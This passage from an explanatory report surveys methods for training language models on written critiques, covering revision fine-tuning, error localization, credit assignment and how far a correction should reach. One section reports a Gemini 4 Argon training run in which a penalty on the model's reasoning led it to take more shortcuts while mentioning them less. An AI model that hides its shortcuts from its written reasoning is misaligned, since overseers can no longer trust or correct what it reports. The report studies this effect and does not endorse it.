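The human corrections in the comparison also came only from the researchers, who could revise one if the robot still failed, though most worked the first time. They had chosen the ranges for "slightly", "more" and "much" after a few trials in simulation, so they had a better idea than most people of how far "more" would move the arm. It's unclear how many other people would think to write "down, more, 0.0 to 0.5 seconds" after watching a robot get stuck at a drawer.

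## Revising an answer after a critique, and training on the revision

A language model's answer stays on the screen while someone criticises it, so nobody has to estimate a reaction delay or specify a time window. The model still has to work out which part of the answer the critic means. One training method never asks it to state its conclusion:

1. The model drafts an answer to a question.
2. A person or another model writes a critique of the draft.
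3. The model reads the question, the draft and the critique, and writes a revision.
4. Developers fine-tune the model to give the revision in reply to the original question. They leave out the draft and the critique, because future users will ask the question without them.

Attribution happens in step 3, but the only record of it is the difference between the draft and the revision. This record is unreliable because a model that rewrites a whole answer also changes some wording for no particular reason. Step 4 trains the model to produce everything in the revision, whether or not the critic asked for it.

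### One critique, two revisions

Suppose a user asks about the Norse voyages to North America, and the model gives the four-sentence answer in the first column below. The critic writes, "This is too confident." The evidence for the first three sentences is strong, but historians are unsure why the settlers left.

| Draft | Revision A | Revision B |
|---|---|---|
| Norse sailors reached North America about 1,000 years ago. | Unchanged | Norse sailors probably reached North America about 1,000 years ago. |
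| They built a settlement in Newfoundland. | Unchanged | They seem to have built a settlement in Newfoundland. |
| They were cutting wood there in 1021. | Unchanged | They may have been cutting wood there in 1021. |
| They left because of fighting with local people. | They may have left because of fighting with local people. | They may have left because of fighting with local people. |

Fine-tuning adjusts the network to lower this quantity, the loss:

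loss = −Σ log P(word | question, earlier words of the revision)

The sum covers every word of the revision and has no term for the critique. Revision A therefore trains the model to state three well-supported facts plainly and to hedge a doubtful explanation, while Revision B trains it to hedge all four sentences. If the critic meant only the last sentence, three of the four changes in Revision B are ones the critic didn't ask for.

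A single example would hardly affect a model. But if the model responds to thousands of critiques this way, it will learn to hedge whatever it writes. Developers could easily miss the problem, because revision B does fix the sentence the critic objected to. Both versions would pass a check that tests only whether the revision addresses the critique.

### Early training on written feedback

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used this method to improve summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, a version of GPT-3 wrote a summary and a paid annotator described its most important shortcoming. The model then wrote five revisions and estimated how likely each was to incorporate the feedback. The researchers kept the revision with the highest estimate for each post, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the posts and these revisions.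 Their example of the scoring question covers whether the new text incorporates the feedback, but not what else changed.

On a separate set of posts, human judges found that the chosen revisions resolved the annotator's main complaint 57.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for revisions the model wrote without seeing any feedback. If the training revisions were similar, about four in ten of the revisions the model learned from left that complaint unresolved.

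Many of those revisions may still have been better summaries. People preferred the chosen revisions to the drafts 69.1% of the time, but they also preferred revisions written without feedback to the drafts 59.4% of the time. Some of the improvement therefore came from rewriting alone, and a developer who judged the revisions only by quality would overestimate how well the model had understood the critiques.

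The wording of the feedback also seems to matter. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), an earlier version of the work, used only 100 pieces of feedback, and people preferred the resulting summaries to human ones 51% of the time. In the later study, a model trained on 100 pieces did worse than the model that had written the drafts. Scheurer and colleagues suggest the results differ partly because the researchers had written the earlier feedback themselves and often said what the new summary should include. The paid annotators in the later study wrote more varied comments.

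They also ran a small test in which the model had to remove up to three named words from a sentence containing up to ten offensive words. The output had to match the correct sentence exactly, so a model failed if it left in a named word or changed anything else. The largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%. These scores don't distinguish between the two kinds of error.

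### Three kinds of critique in Critique-GRPO

Training a model to imitate a revision assumes that the revision is good. A newer method, Critique-GRPO, also scores the revision (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*). It builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question, scores each one and makes the above-average answers more probable. If correct answers score 1 and wrong ones score 0, the model learns nothing from a question when every sampled answer is wrong, because none is above average.

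The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on scores alone. It still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions. They then gave it one of three kinds of critique on these failures and asked it to revise its answers. In a separate experiment, they used each kind of critique throughout training and averaged the model's accuracy over eight sets of maths, science and general questions. Training on scores alone gave an average accuracy of 42.7% at best.

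| Critique | Correct revisions | Failed questions solved | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 2.09% | 7.05% | 44.6% |
| Also gives the correct answer | 1.98% | 6.88% | 45.3% |
| Goes through the solution step by step | 36.47% | 55.37% | 47.1% |

Giving the model the correct answer made almost no difference to its revisions, which is surprising because it could have copied the answer. The step-by-step critiques helped far more, even though only about 60% of them counted as valid. These critiques can both show where the solution went wrong and explain how to fix it, so this comparison doesn't show how much each helped.

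Zhang and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the location of an error should help. If a solution has five steps with ten options for each, there are 100,000 possible solutions, and each verdict of "wrong" rules out only one. A critic who always identifies the first wrong step lets the model settle the steps one by one, in at most 5 × 10 = 50 tries. The argument assumes that the critic never misidentifies that step.

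During training, the model writes revisions only for questions where all its original answers were wrong. The system adds a few of these revisions to the group of original answers, choosing correct ones first and random ones if none is correct. Suppose it adds one correct revision to seven wrong answers. The average score is 1/8, so the revision gets an advantage of 1 − 0.125 = +0.875 and each wrong answer gets −0.125. Training then makes the revision more likely as a reply to the question alone, as in the earlier method.

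Every word of the revision gets that same +0.875, including words that the model changed for no good reason. The system also gives extra weight to words in the revision to which the model currently assigns low probability, so that it learns faster from unfamiliar solutions, but these words can include needless changes. In maths, requiring a correct final answer limits the damage, but a revision prompted by "this is too confident" has no final answer to check.

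The accuracy figures also suggest that much of the gain doesn't depend on what the critique contains. On the hardest questions, the bare verdict produced a correct revision only about 2% of the time, yet training with it gave nearly half the improvement that step-by-step critiques did. Revisions may succeed more often earlier in training, when the remaining errors are easier. The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time, and the last part, extra weight on improbable words, contributed 3.1 of the 4.4 points gained over training on scores alone.

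### Finding the fault and repairing it

A critic who writes "this is wrong" leaves the model to find the mistake. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can correct them. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to simple tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. Human annotators worked on four of the tasks and agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. The best model, GPT-4, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, in 52.9% of cases.

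The researchers then told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was and had it continue from just before that point. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they chose the step at random. They concluded that finding mistakes was the main obstacle, but more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with this help.

Up to 11% of initially correct answers became wrong. The net effect depends on how often the model was right before revising, as with the robot corrections that Kwon and colleagues replayed. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, on one task, the procedure would raise accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

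Later models find mistakes better in some settings. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had models write each observation, calculation or deduction as a separate step. When a checker rejected the final answer, the model named its first faulty step and started again from there. Models corrected 34% more wrong answers this way than when the same reasoning was written as continuous text, and larger models located their errors more precisely. A vague critique may therefore be easier to use when the draft has clear parts.

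Models still have trouble locating mistakes in long tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, to find the first mistake in records of AI agents at work, many of them dozens of steps long. The best result was 26.8% for software tasks and 32.3% for tasks on a computer terminal. A much smaller model did better after the researchers trained it for this purpose.

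An early mistake may cause later ones, so a model that revises the most obviously wrong step may fix a consequence and leave the cause in place. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), the strongest model judged 81.6% of individual steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of cases.

For the newest models, repairing an error may now be harder than locating it, at least in short solutions. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to locate and repair a smaller model's errors on graduate-level science questions. A second model checked a sample of 12 and confirmed 11 of the locations, but only 6 of the 11 repairs. Tyen and colleagues found the opposite pattern, although the sample here is tiny and the checker could be wrong.

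### When a good critique doesn't help

Feedback based on the correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct revision. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where available, the full solution. A filter hid the final answer if it appeared in the feedback.

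The models improved quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME, a maths competition, even the best ended 15 to 25 points below the accuracy that the researchers estimated for a model that used all the feedback. The researchers then examined the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 still failed. Depending on the task, they attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to "feedback resistance", meaning that the model didn't incorporate clear, accurate feedback. They attributed most of the rest to poor feedback.

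The researchers tested several possible causes of this resistance. Confidence in the first answer didn't predict it, and neither did the number of reasoning steps or how familiar the subject was likely to be from training data. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Two of the models did better when made to choose answers they hadn't tried before, but this didn't close the gap.

The category "resistance" covers any failure to use feedback, although the word suggests that a model understands the feedback and refuses to accept it. In one task, models had to multiply using unfamiliar rules, and none exceeded 20% accuracy after ten attempts. They may have been unable to do it. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to an option after being told it was wrong, which looks more like refusal.

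Poor critiques are a separate problem. In *Seq@K*, Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on specialist tasks with detailed lists of requirements. After a critique, models met 73.8% of the requirements their first answers had failed if the critic could see the list, but 36.8% if it couldn't. That was about the same as the 36.5% they met by trying again without a critique.

### What a revision damages

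A model can do what the critic asked and still make the answer worse. Chen, Li and colleagues measured this in *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), using five AI agents that search the web and write long reports. Each question came with a list of points a good report should cover. A language model wrote feedback asking for one missing point, and the researchers compared the reports before and after revision.

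They measured the damage with a *break rate*:

break rate = covered points that scored lower after the revision / all points covered before it

The agents added the requested point more than 90% of the time, but their break rate averaged 31%. If a report covers ten points and the user asks for an eleventh, an average agent will probably add it and weaken or lose about three of the original ten. Overall coverage fell for four of the five agents. The break rate averaged 21% even for formatting requests, which shouldn't affect the content.

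These requests were explicit, so misunderstanding them can't explain most of the damage. When the researchers asked the agents only to reflect on the report and revise it, the break rate averaged about 13%, so the agents apparently did more harm when they had something specific to change. Some of the measured damage could also come from the language model that graded the reports, if it scored the same content differently the second time.

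Chen and colleagues also tried to limit the damage. On a smaller set of questions, OpenAI's research agent had a break rate of 29.6%. Turning the feedback into a detailed editing plan reduced this to 16.1%, and giving the revision to a separate model reduced it to 10.7%. But the share of cited claims supported by their sources fell by 30 percentage points with the separate model, compared with 22 without it. Later revisions could also undo earlier ones. One agent satisfied 90% of requests after its first revision, but after its third, it satisfied only 66% of all the requests made so far.

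The agents in these tests used older models, but newer ones have similar problems. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions. It classified 44% as addressing all of the feedback, 34% as addressing some and 22% as addressing none. Many revisions that addressed all of the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement that the previous attempt had met. This happened most often in tasks with many requirements.

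Fine-tuning on such revisions would teach the model to repeat the damage. If a revision deleted a paragraph, for example, the model would learn to write the answer without it. Checking that each revision fulfils the request wouldn't catch this, so developers would also have to compare the revision with the draft and reject changes that the critique doesn't explain.

### Wrong target, inability or rejection

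A revision may fail because the model changed the wrong part of the answer, because it found the right part but couldn't fix it, or because it rejected the critique as mistaken. Developers need to know which of these happened, since a clearer critique helps only in the first case and more practice at the task helps only in the second. In the third case, the model may have been right to reject the critique.

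*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to isolating a model's ability to make a requested change. A program told each model exactly which requirements its text still failed, for example that it was 12 words too long, and allowed eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for a small Qwen model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The feedback was clear and hard to dispute, so most failures were probably due to inability. The best models had almost no trouble with these mechanical edits, but this doesn't show that they could repair a flawed argument.

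Other failures are harder to explain. In one of Yen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 was instructed to advise users on side jobs and decline unrelated questions. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, the model answered, and was then told it should have declined. In each revision, it kept its argument and changed only the job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to painting commissions. GPT-5.2 can surely write a refusal, so it either misidentified the behaviour being criticised or rejected the critique, but its answers alone don't show which.

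A developer could test these explanations by giving fresh copies of the model the same question and draft, and changing one thing at a time. A useful technique from *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* is to turn each error into a short, separate question that tests only the knowledge or reasoning needed at that point. The table shows the result to expect under each explanation.

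| Test | Wrong target | Inability | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point out the exact fault in the draft | Succeeds | Fails | Probably fails |
| Ask about the faulty step as a separate question | Succeeds | Fails | Usually succeeds |
| Ask for the change even if the model disagrees | Changes the wrong part | Fails | Succeeds |

For the Norse answer, the developer could write, "The fourth sentence is too confident." Suppose the model had responded to the earlier critique by hedging every sentence. If it now hedges only the fourth, it had misunderstood which part of the answer the critique referred to. Suppose instead that the model had changed nothing. If it still leaves the fourth sentence alone, but hedges it when the developer asks for the change even if the model disagrees, it had rejected the critique.

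Pointing out the exact fault may also persuade a model that had understood the critique but rejected it, and the developer could then mistake that rejection for a misunderstanding of what the critique referred to. It would help to ask the model beforehand which sentence it thinks the critic means and whether it agrees, although its reply may not match what it then does. It would also help to repeat each test and compare the results with plain retries. Yen and colleagues' models fixed more than a third of their failed requirements on plain retries, so a single success after a clearer critique is very weak evidence that the clarification helped.

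## Assigning a critique to particular words and steps in training

Training on a revision teaches the model a new answer to replace the old one. Developers can instead keep the old answer and adjust the probability of each word in it. They then have to decide which words the critique should make less likely. The most common training methods avoid this decision by giving every word the same score.

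### One score for every word

Language models write one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. After the model has answered a question, *policy-gradient* training changes the network in this direction:

Σ A × ∇ log P(token | question, earlier tokens)

The sum covers every token in the answer. The term ∇ log P is the change to the network that would make a token more probable. The number A, called the *advantage*, sets how large the change is and whether it makes the token more or less probable. In GRPO, described in the previous section, A is the answer's score minus the average score of all the sampled answers, so it is the same for every token in an answer.

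Suppose a shop sells 14 pens at £3 each and 6 notebooks at £5 each, and takes £10 off the bill. A model works out the bill eight times and gets the right answer, £62, three times. If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.375. One of the wrong answers goes like this:

| Step | What the model wrote | Sound? | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The pens cost 14 × 3 = 42. | Yes | −0.375 |
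| 2 | The notebooks cost 6 × 5 = 30. | Yes | −0.375 |
| 3 | Together they cost 42 + 30 = 82. | No | −0.375 |
| 4 | After the discount, that is 82 − 10 = 72. | Yes, given step 3 | −0.375 |
| 5 | The bill is £72. | Yes, given step 4 | −0.375 |

The model made one mistake, but training makes all five steps less likely, including two correct multiplications. Steps 4 and 5 contain wrong numbers only because they carry the error forward.

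Some of this misplaced blame cancels out over many answers. If all eight answers begin with step 1, that step gets +0.625 three times and −0.375 five times, which sums to zero. The wrong addition appears only in wrong answers, so its total is negative. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) calls a single score a crude approximation that still works for shorter tasks. The score becomes less informative for agents that take 10 to 100 turns or more, because one bad action on turn 3 can cause dozens of good actions after it to get the same penalty.

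The cancelling also requires several answers to compare. A user who writes "that total is wrong" has usually seen only one, so nothing offsets the blame that falls on the other four steps.

### Penalizing the steps that a judge names

One remedy is to ask a second language model, the *judge*, which steps were wrong. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, use an ordinary language model with no special training for this. It reads the whole answer once and lists the faulty steps, and a program checks the final answer. Each token then gets this score:

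token score = W₁ × answer score − W₂ × (1 if the token is in a faulty step, otherwise 0)

With W₁ = 2 and W₂ = 1, tokens in a right answer score 2, or 1 if they belong to a faulty step. If a wrong answer scores 0, the tokens in step 3 of the shop problem score −1 and the rest score 0. The four sound steps could still have a negative advantage if training compares them with tokens in right answers, but step 3 gets a larger penalty.

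The researchers keep W₁ larger than W₂ because models penalised heavily for faulty steps wrote longer answers made up of simple, correct steps, and got fewer final answers right.

The system collects several critiques of each answer to reduce the effect of the judge's mistakes. It can penalize a step only when every critique names it, or when at least half do. Suppose a judge catches an error 70% of the time and wrongly names a correct step 20% of the time. Requiring two independent critiques to agree would cut false blame to 4%, but also the share of errors caught to 49%. Two critiques from the same model probably share some mistakes, so false blame would fall by less than this.

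CAPO did better than supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning without step-level scores on four maths tests and three tests in other areas. The models were small by current standards, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The method also suits maths because a calculation is right or wrong regardless of the reader's opinion, but a critic who says "this is too confident" may be objecting to a sentence that contains no error of logic or arithmetic.

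### Matching a critique to phrases

In *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o writes a critique of an answer, then marks phrases in the answer as good or poor. The critique has to support each mark. Each token scores +1 in a good phrase, −1 in a poor phrase and 0 elsewhere. These scores replace the single advantage A in the policy gradient.

A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, learns from GPT-4o's examples to write the critique and the marks, and supplies them while the main model trains. The researchers also tried the method with critiques written by people. On summaries, code and general questions, Text2Grad outperformed training on a single score for each answer.

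An omission is hard to handle this way because there are no words to mark. In one of the paper's examples, the critique says that a summary leaves out a character's worry that a manuscript may be rejected. The phrases "first time author" and "finding a good editor" are marked as poor, although the critique mentions neither. Training would make the model less likely to write those phrases without directly making it more likely to mention the worry.

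The smaller model often disagreed with the reference labels about which words were poor. The table shows how well it did on each task.

| Task | Words it marked as poor that were poor in the labels | Poor words in the labels that it found |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 58% | 43% |
| General questions | 46% | 22% |
| Code | 84% | 71% |

On general questions, more than half of the words the model blamed were not marked in the labels, and it missed nearly four in five of the words that were. It did much better on code, where a fault is easier to tie to particular words. Exact overlap may be too strict a test, because two careful readers could mark different words for the same complaint. In a separate assessment, human evaluators rated the model's accuracy at 82% to 94%.

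Marking more words didn't help. When GPT-4o reasoned about the critique first, it marked about 30% of the tokens. Marking 70% added noise by including words that were irrelevant or only stylistic.

Even when a critique is matched to the right words, it also affects some correct ones. Each token's advantage includes the scores of later tokens, discounted by distance, because an early choice of words can lead to a later fault. At a typical discount of 0.95 per token, a token 20 places before a poor one receives about 36% of its negative score (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), before the system subtracts the expected score. In the shop problem, a penalty on step 3 would also fall on the correct multiplication in step 2.

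### Comparing word probabilities with and without feedback

A model can also attribute the feedback itself, without a judge. In *self-distillation*, it writes an answer, receives feedback, and then recalculates how probable each token of its original answer is now that it has read the feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, define the advantage of a token as:

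A = log [P(token | question, feedback, earlier tokens) / P(token | question, earlier tokens)]

If the feedback makes a token less probable, A is negative, and training makes the model less likely to write that token when it sees only the question. The model doesn't write a revision, whereas Song and colleagues train on the answer that the model writes after the feedback, an approach closer to the methods in the previous section.

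In one example, the user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to *n*. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the feedback lowers the probability of "+ 1" from 0.9 to 0.1 and that of "return" from 0.99 to 0.98, the advantages are −2.2 and −0.01, so nearly all the blame falls on "+ 1". These probabilities are invented, but the researchers found a similar pattern when they ran the example on a small model, with large negative values in a few places and values near zero elsewhere.

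With error messages and failed tests as feedback, the method raised accuracy on a set of programming problems to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO, and needed only a quarter as many answers to match GRPO's final result. When there was no written feedback, the researchers showed the model one of its own correct answers to the same question. The method then averaged 70.2% on science and tool-use tasks, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, although GRPO was ahead in biology after five hours of training with both models tested.

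Critiques in ordinary language can replace error messages. *MulFeRL* (2026) compares its own method with self-distillation that uses critiques written by GPT-4o.

Self-distillation helped larger models more, probably because it depends on the model understanding the feedback. It has no separate check on that understanding. If a model applied "This is too confident" to all four sentences about the Norse voyages, it would assign all four a lower probability after reading the critique, and training would then make them less likely.

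A second weakness is that the method compares one token at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) shows that this can miss the delayed effects of an early decision. For example, a model may choose an unsuitable approach in its first line and then carry it out without error. The paper proposes a version of self-distillation that accounts for these effects.

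### When better predictions make a worse lesson

Reading feedback may help a model write better answers, but training it to match probabilities computed with the feedback can make it worse. In *CoCA*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found this when the feedback was a *rubric*, a list of criteria each worth a number of points. They measured the average score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on seven medical and scientific tests.

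| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on the total rubric score | 60.3% |
| Self-distillation with the rubric | 50.4% |
| Both together | 56.7% |

Self-distillation lowered the score both alone and combined with reinforcement learning. The researchers explain this with a proof about a single choice of the next token. As an invented example, suppose a model can continue its answer in three ways, two good and one bad.

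| Continuation | Quality | Probability without the rubric | Probability with the rubric | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 0.10 | 0.001 | −4.6 |
| B | Good | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.4 |
| C | Bad | 0.50 | 0.399 | −0.2 |

With the rubric, the model produces a good continuation 60% of the time instead of 50%. But it now almost never produces A, one of the good continuations, and the logarithm turns that into a very large penalty. Weighted by how often the model produces each continuation without the rubric, the log ratios average −0.60 for the good continuations and −0.23 for the bad one. A small training step therefore makes the bad continuation more common in the simplified update that the researchers analyse. The proof shows that this can happen, but not that it caused the drop in their experiment.

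### A separate budget for each criterion

CoCA uses the rubric to decide where credit goes, but not whether it is positive or negative. A judge marks each answer as meeting or failing each criterion, and the system calculates a budget for every criterion:

budget = points × (1 if the answer meets it, otherwise 0, minus the share of sampled answers that meet it) / total points

Suppose a medical rubric gives one point for stating the correct dose and one for saying when to see a doctor, and half of the sampled answers meet each criterion. An answer that states the wrong dose but says when to see a doctor gets −0.25 for the first criterion and +0.25 for the second. Standard training adds these together, so the answer's advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

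CoCA spreads each budget over the tokens by comparing the model's predictions with and without that one criterion. Tokens where the predictions change most get the largest weights, and the weights average 1, so the total credit for the criterion stays the same. Suppose the answer has two sentences of equal length, and each gets a weight of 1.8 for its own criterion and 0.2 for the other. The sentence about the dose then receives −0.25 × 1.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = −0.40, and the sentence about seeing a doctor receives +0.40.

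This could work better than marking phrases when an answer leaves something out. If an answer never mentions the dose, the criterion "states the correct dose" may change the model's predictions most at the point where the dose should have come. The negative credit would then fall on the words the model wrote there instead.

CoCA improved on standard rubric training by an average of 4.2%. Answers met more of the criteria they had previously failed and continued to meet more of those they had already met, which suggests less collateral change. The method relies on the judge's marks and on the assumption that a criterion changes the predictions most where it is relevant. According to the researchers' analysis, CoCA gives irrelevant tokens less credit than an even split does if relevant tokens show larger changes on average and the weights aren't too concentrated.

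*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in tasks where a program can check each part of the output. Its model uses a product's picture and description to predict the product's weight, its dimensions and whether it folds. If the first two predictions are wrong, the total score can be low enough that training makes the model less likely to repeat a correct prediction about folding and the reasoning that led to it.

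The method uses the network's *attention*, which measures how strongly it draws on each earlier token when writing a new one. The sentences that get the most attention from the "folds" prediction share the credit for it. Adding this to GRPO reduced the error in weight by 5.74 percentage points and raised the accuracy measure for folding by 1.76. Attention is only an estimate of which sentences mattered, so when it doesn't clearly favour any part of the output, sentences get the ordinary score for the whole answer.

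### Trusting a judge or running the task again

A judge that attributes an error to the wrong step can make training worse. As the previous section described, models often misidentify where the first mistake occurred, especially in long records of agents at work.

Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a judge only to suggest where to look. Their method, PROVER, trains agents on tasks that either succeed or fail, such as finding objects in a simulated house:

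1. **Propose.** The judge compares a successful attempt with failed attempts at the same task. It picks out a few consecutive turns that may explain the difference.
2. **Verify.** The system restores the simulation to its state just before those turns and lets the agent finish the task several times. It then does the same from just after them.
3. **Credit.** If the agent succeeds more often from the later point, the system adds the difference, multiplied by a fixed factor, to the advantage of every token in those turns.

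For example, an agent looking for a mug may search the same cupboard repeatedly in the failed attempts but check the worktop in the successful one. If it succeeds in three of eight reruns started before the move to the worktop and six of eight started after it, the move raised its success rate by an estimated 0.375.

PROVER's average relative improvement over GRPO across three kinds of task was 9.91% with a 2-billion-parameter model and 7.12% with a 4-billion-parameter model. It also had the best average of all the methods compared. One of these used the same language model as a judge but turned its verdicts directly into credit, and another gave GRPO extra attempts to compensate for PROVER's reruns. This is good evidence that checking the verdicts helps, though the method that used them directly also differed in other ways, such as scoring every action instead of one short segment.

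Reruns are noisy too. Suppose the turns make no difference, and the agent has a 50% chance of success both before and after them. With eight reruns from each point, it will still succeed more often from the later point about 40% of the time. PROVER ignores negative estimates, so these lucky results don't cancel out, and some useless turns will get extra credit.

PROVER adds credit only within successful attempts, so it would leave all five steps of the wrong shop solution with the same penalty. But the same kind of test could locate the error. If seven of eight reruns from just before step 3 reach £62 and none do from just after it, step 3 lowered the chance of success by 0.875. Steps 4 and 5 made no difference, because the chance was already zero.

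The methods described so far learn from different kinds of feedback:

| Method | What it learns from | What decides which words get the credit or blame |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | A checked final answer | Nothing, since every word gets the same score |
| CAPO | A checked final answer and a judge's list of faulty steps | The judge |
| Text2Grad | Free-form critiques | A model that matches the critique to phrases |
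| Self-distillation | Error messages, failed tests or free-form critiques | The change in the model's own predictions |
| CoCA | A judge's marks on each criterion of a rubric | The change in the model's own predictions |
| AnchorCredit | Checks on each part of the output | The network's attention |
| PROVER | Success or failure at the task | A judge's suggestion, tested by reruns |

Only Text2Grad and self-distillation can use a comment such as "this is too confident" as written, and neither reruns the task to check whether it attributed the comment to the right words or steps.

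Rerunning the model from a step can't easily show whether a critic had that step in mind, because a rerun estimates only whether the step changed the chance of success. If a user complains that a report is condescending, rerunning the model from each paragraph is useful only if developers can score condescension, and they would probably need a judge for that.

A rerun must also start from the same state as the original attempt. Zhang argues that a judge's credit scores are only a proxy for what caused an outcome until someone compares them with an appropriate test, such as a rerun from a restored state. Giving the model the text of an earlier attempt may not restore that state. For example, it won't bring back a file the agent deleted.

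Zhang also constructs two situations that produce identical text, actions and outcomes, although the action helps in one and does harm in the other. No method that uses only those records could tell the situations apart. A simulator can often restore the earlier state, but a physical robot that has spilled coffee cannot return to it.

### Dividing a critique among several parts

Many AI systems have several parts, so a critique of the final answer also has to reach the part that caused the fault. *Prompt Codebooks* (Nath, Kumar and Lall, 2026) describes a system that keeps a list of short, reusable instructions, such as one to split a question into smaller ones. For each question, an *encoder* picks a few of these instructions and a *generator* combines them into a prompt. A third model, the *executor*, uses that prompt to answer the question.

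When the answer is wrong, a critic model reads the whole record and compares the answer with the correct one. It writes a general verdict and then separate feedback for each part:

- **The encoder:** Did it pick suitable instructions for this question?
- **The generator:** Did the prompt preserve those instructions and combine them well?
- **Each instruction used:** Was it useful, ambiguous, too broad or harmful?

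Suppose the system fails a question that needs two facts because the executor looked for only one. The encoder may not have picked the instruction to split the question, the generator may have left it out of the prompt, or the wording may have been too vague. The answer looks the same in all three cases, so the critic needs a record of the intermediate steps to tell them apart. If more than one part is at fault, the critic can write feedback for each.

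A language model then rewrites each part using only the feedback meant for that part. Because the parts are text, this doesn't require changing a network. Instructions the encoder didn't pick stay the same, which limits unintended changes. The critic also writes feedback on its own criteria, in case they failed to reveal the fault.

On six sets of tasks, the system beat the best competing method by an average of 3.89 points with one executor and 4.93 with another. These gains come from the whole design, so they don't measure how often the critic correctly identified the part at fault.

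The critic's list leaves out the executor because the researchers keep it fixed. If the executor makes an arithmetic mistake despite a good prompt, the critic can either leave the prompt alone or blame a part that did nothing wrong. Robots that turn every correction into a new command, such as those of Shi and colleagues, have a similar limitation.

### A penalty that changed the wrong behaviour

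A training signal can also affect text that developers didn't mean to change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google didn't use it for any released model.

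The model's use of shortcut-related terms fell by 61% over the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the model could also reduce the penalty by not mentioning them.

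The signal in this case was a numerical penalty, so the result doesn't show how a model would respond to a verbal critique such as "Don't take shortcuts." But several of the methods above turn critiques into negative scores for particular words. If those scores fell on the sentence where a model admits to a shortcut, they could teach the model to leave out the admission but still take the shortcut.

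## How far a correction should reach

An agent that has matched a critique to the right words or steps still has to decide which future situations the critique applies to. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells a language model, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." The user names the emojis, so the target of the correction is clear, but its scope is less clear. The model could remove the emojis from this draft and put them back in the next one, or stop using emojis altogether, even in birthday messages to the user's friends.

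| Scope the model infers | This draft | Next email to the boss | Email to a client | Message to a friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This draft | No emojis | Emojis | Emojis | Emojis |
| Emails to the boss | No emojis | No emojis | Emojis | Emojis |
| All work emails | No emojis | No emojis | No emojis | Emojis |
| Everything | No emojis | No emojis | No emojis | No emojis |

All four readings produce the same corrected draft, so the user can't tell from the draft which one the model has adopted. The wording of the correction supports the second reading. The third is plausible too, since someone who finds emojis unprofessional in an email to a boss may not want a client to see them either. If the model reads the correction too narrowly, the user has to repeat it, and if it reads it too broadly, it changes behaviour the user didn't mean to correct.

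### Training a model on both sides of the boundary

The simplest way to make a correction last is to include it in every later prompt and tell the model to apply it only where it is relevant. Stephan and colleagues found that this caused a lot of overgeneralization. Their own method, C3PO, fine-tunes the model instead, and builds the training data from the user's one sentence:

1. GPT-4 lists the kinds of request that the feedback might concern.
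2. For each kind, it writes *in-scope* prompts, where the model's behaviour should change, and *near-scope* prompts, which look related but shouldn't be affected.
3. The researchers add *out-of-scope* prompts, which they draw at random from an existing collection.
4. The model answers every prompt in its usual way. For the in-scope prompts, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback.

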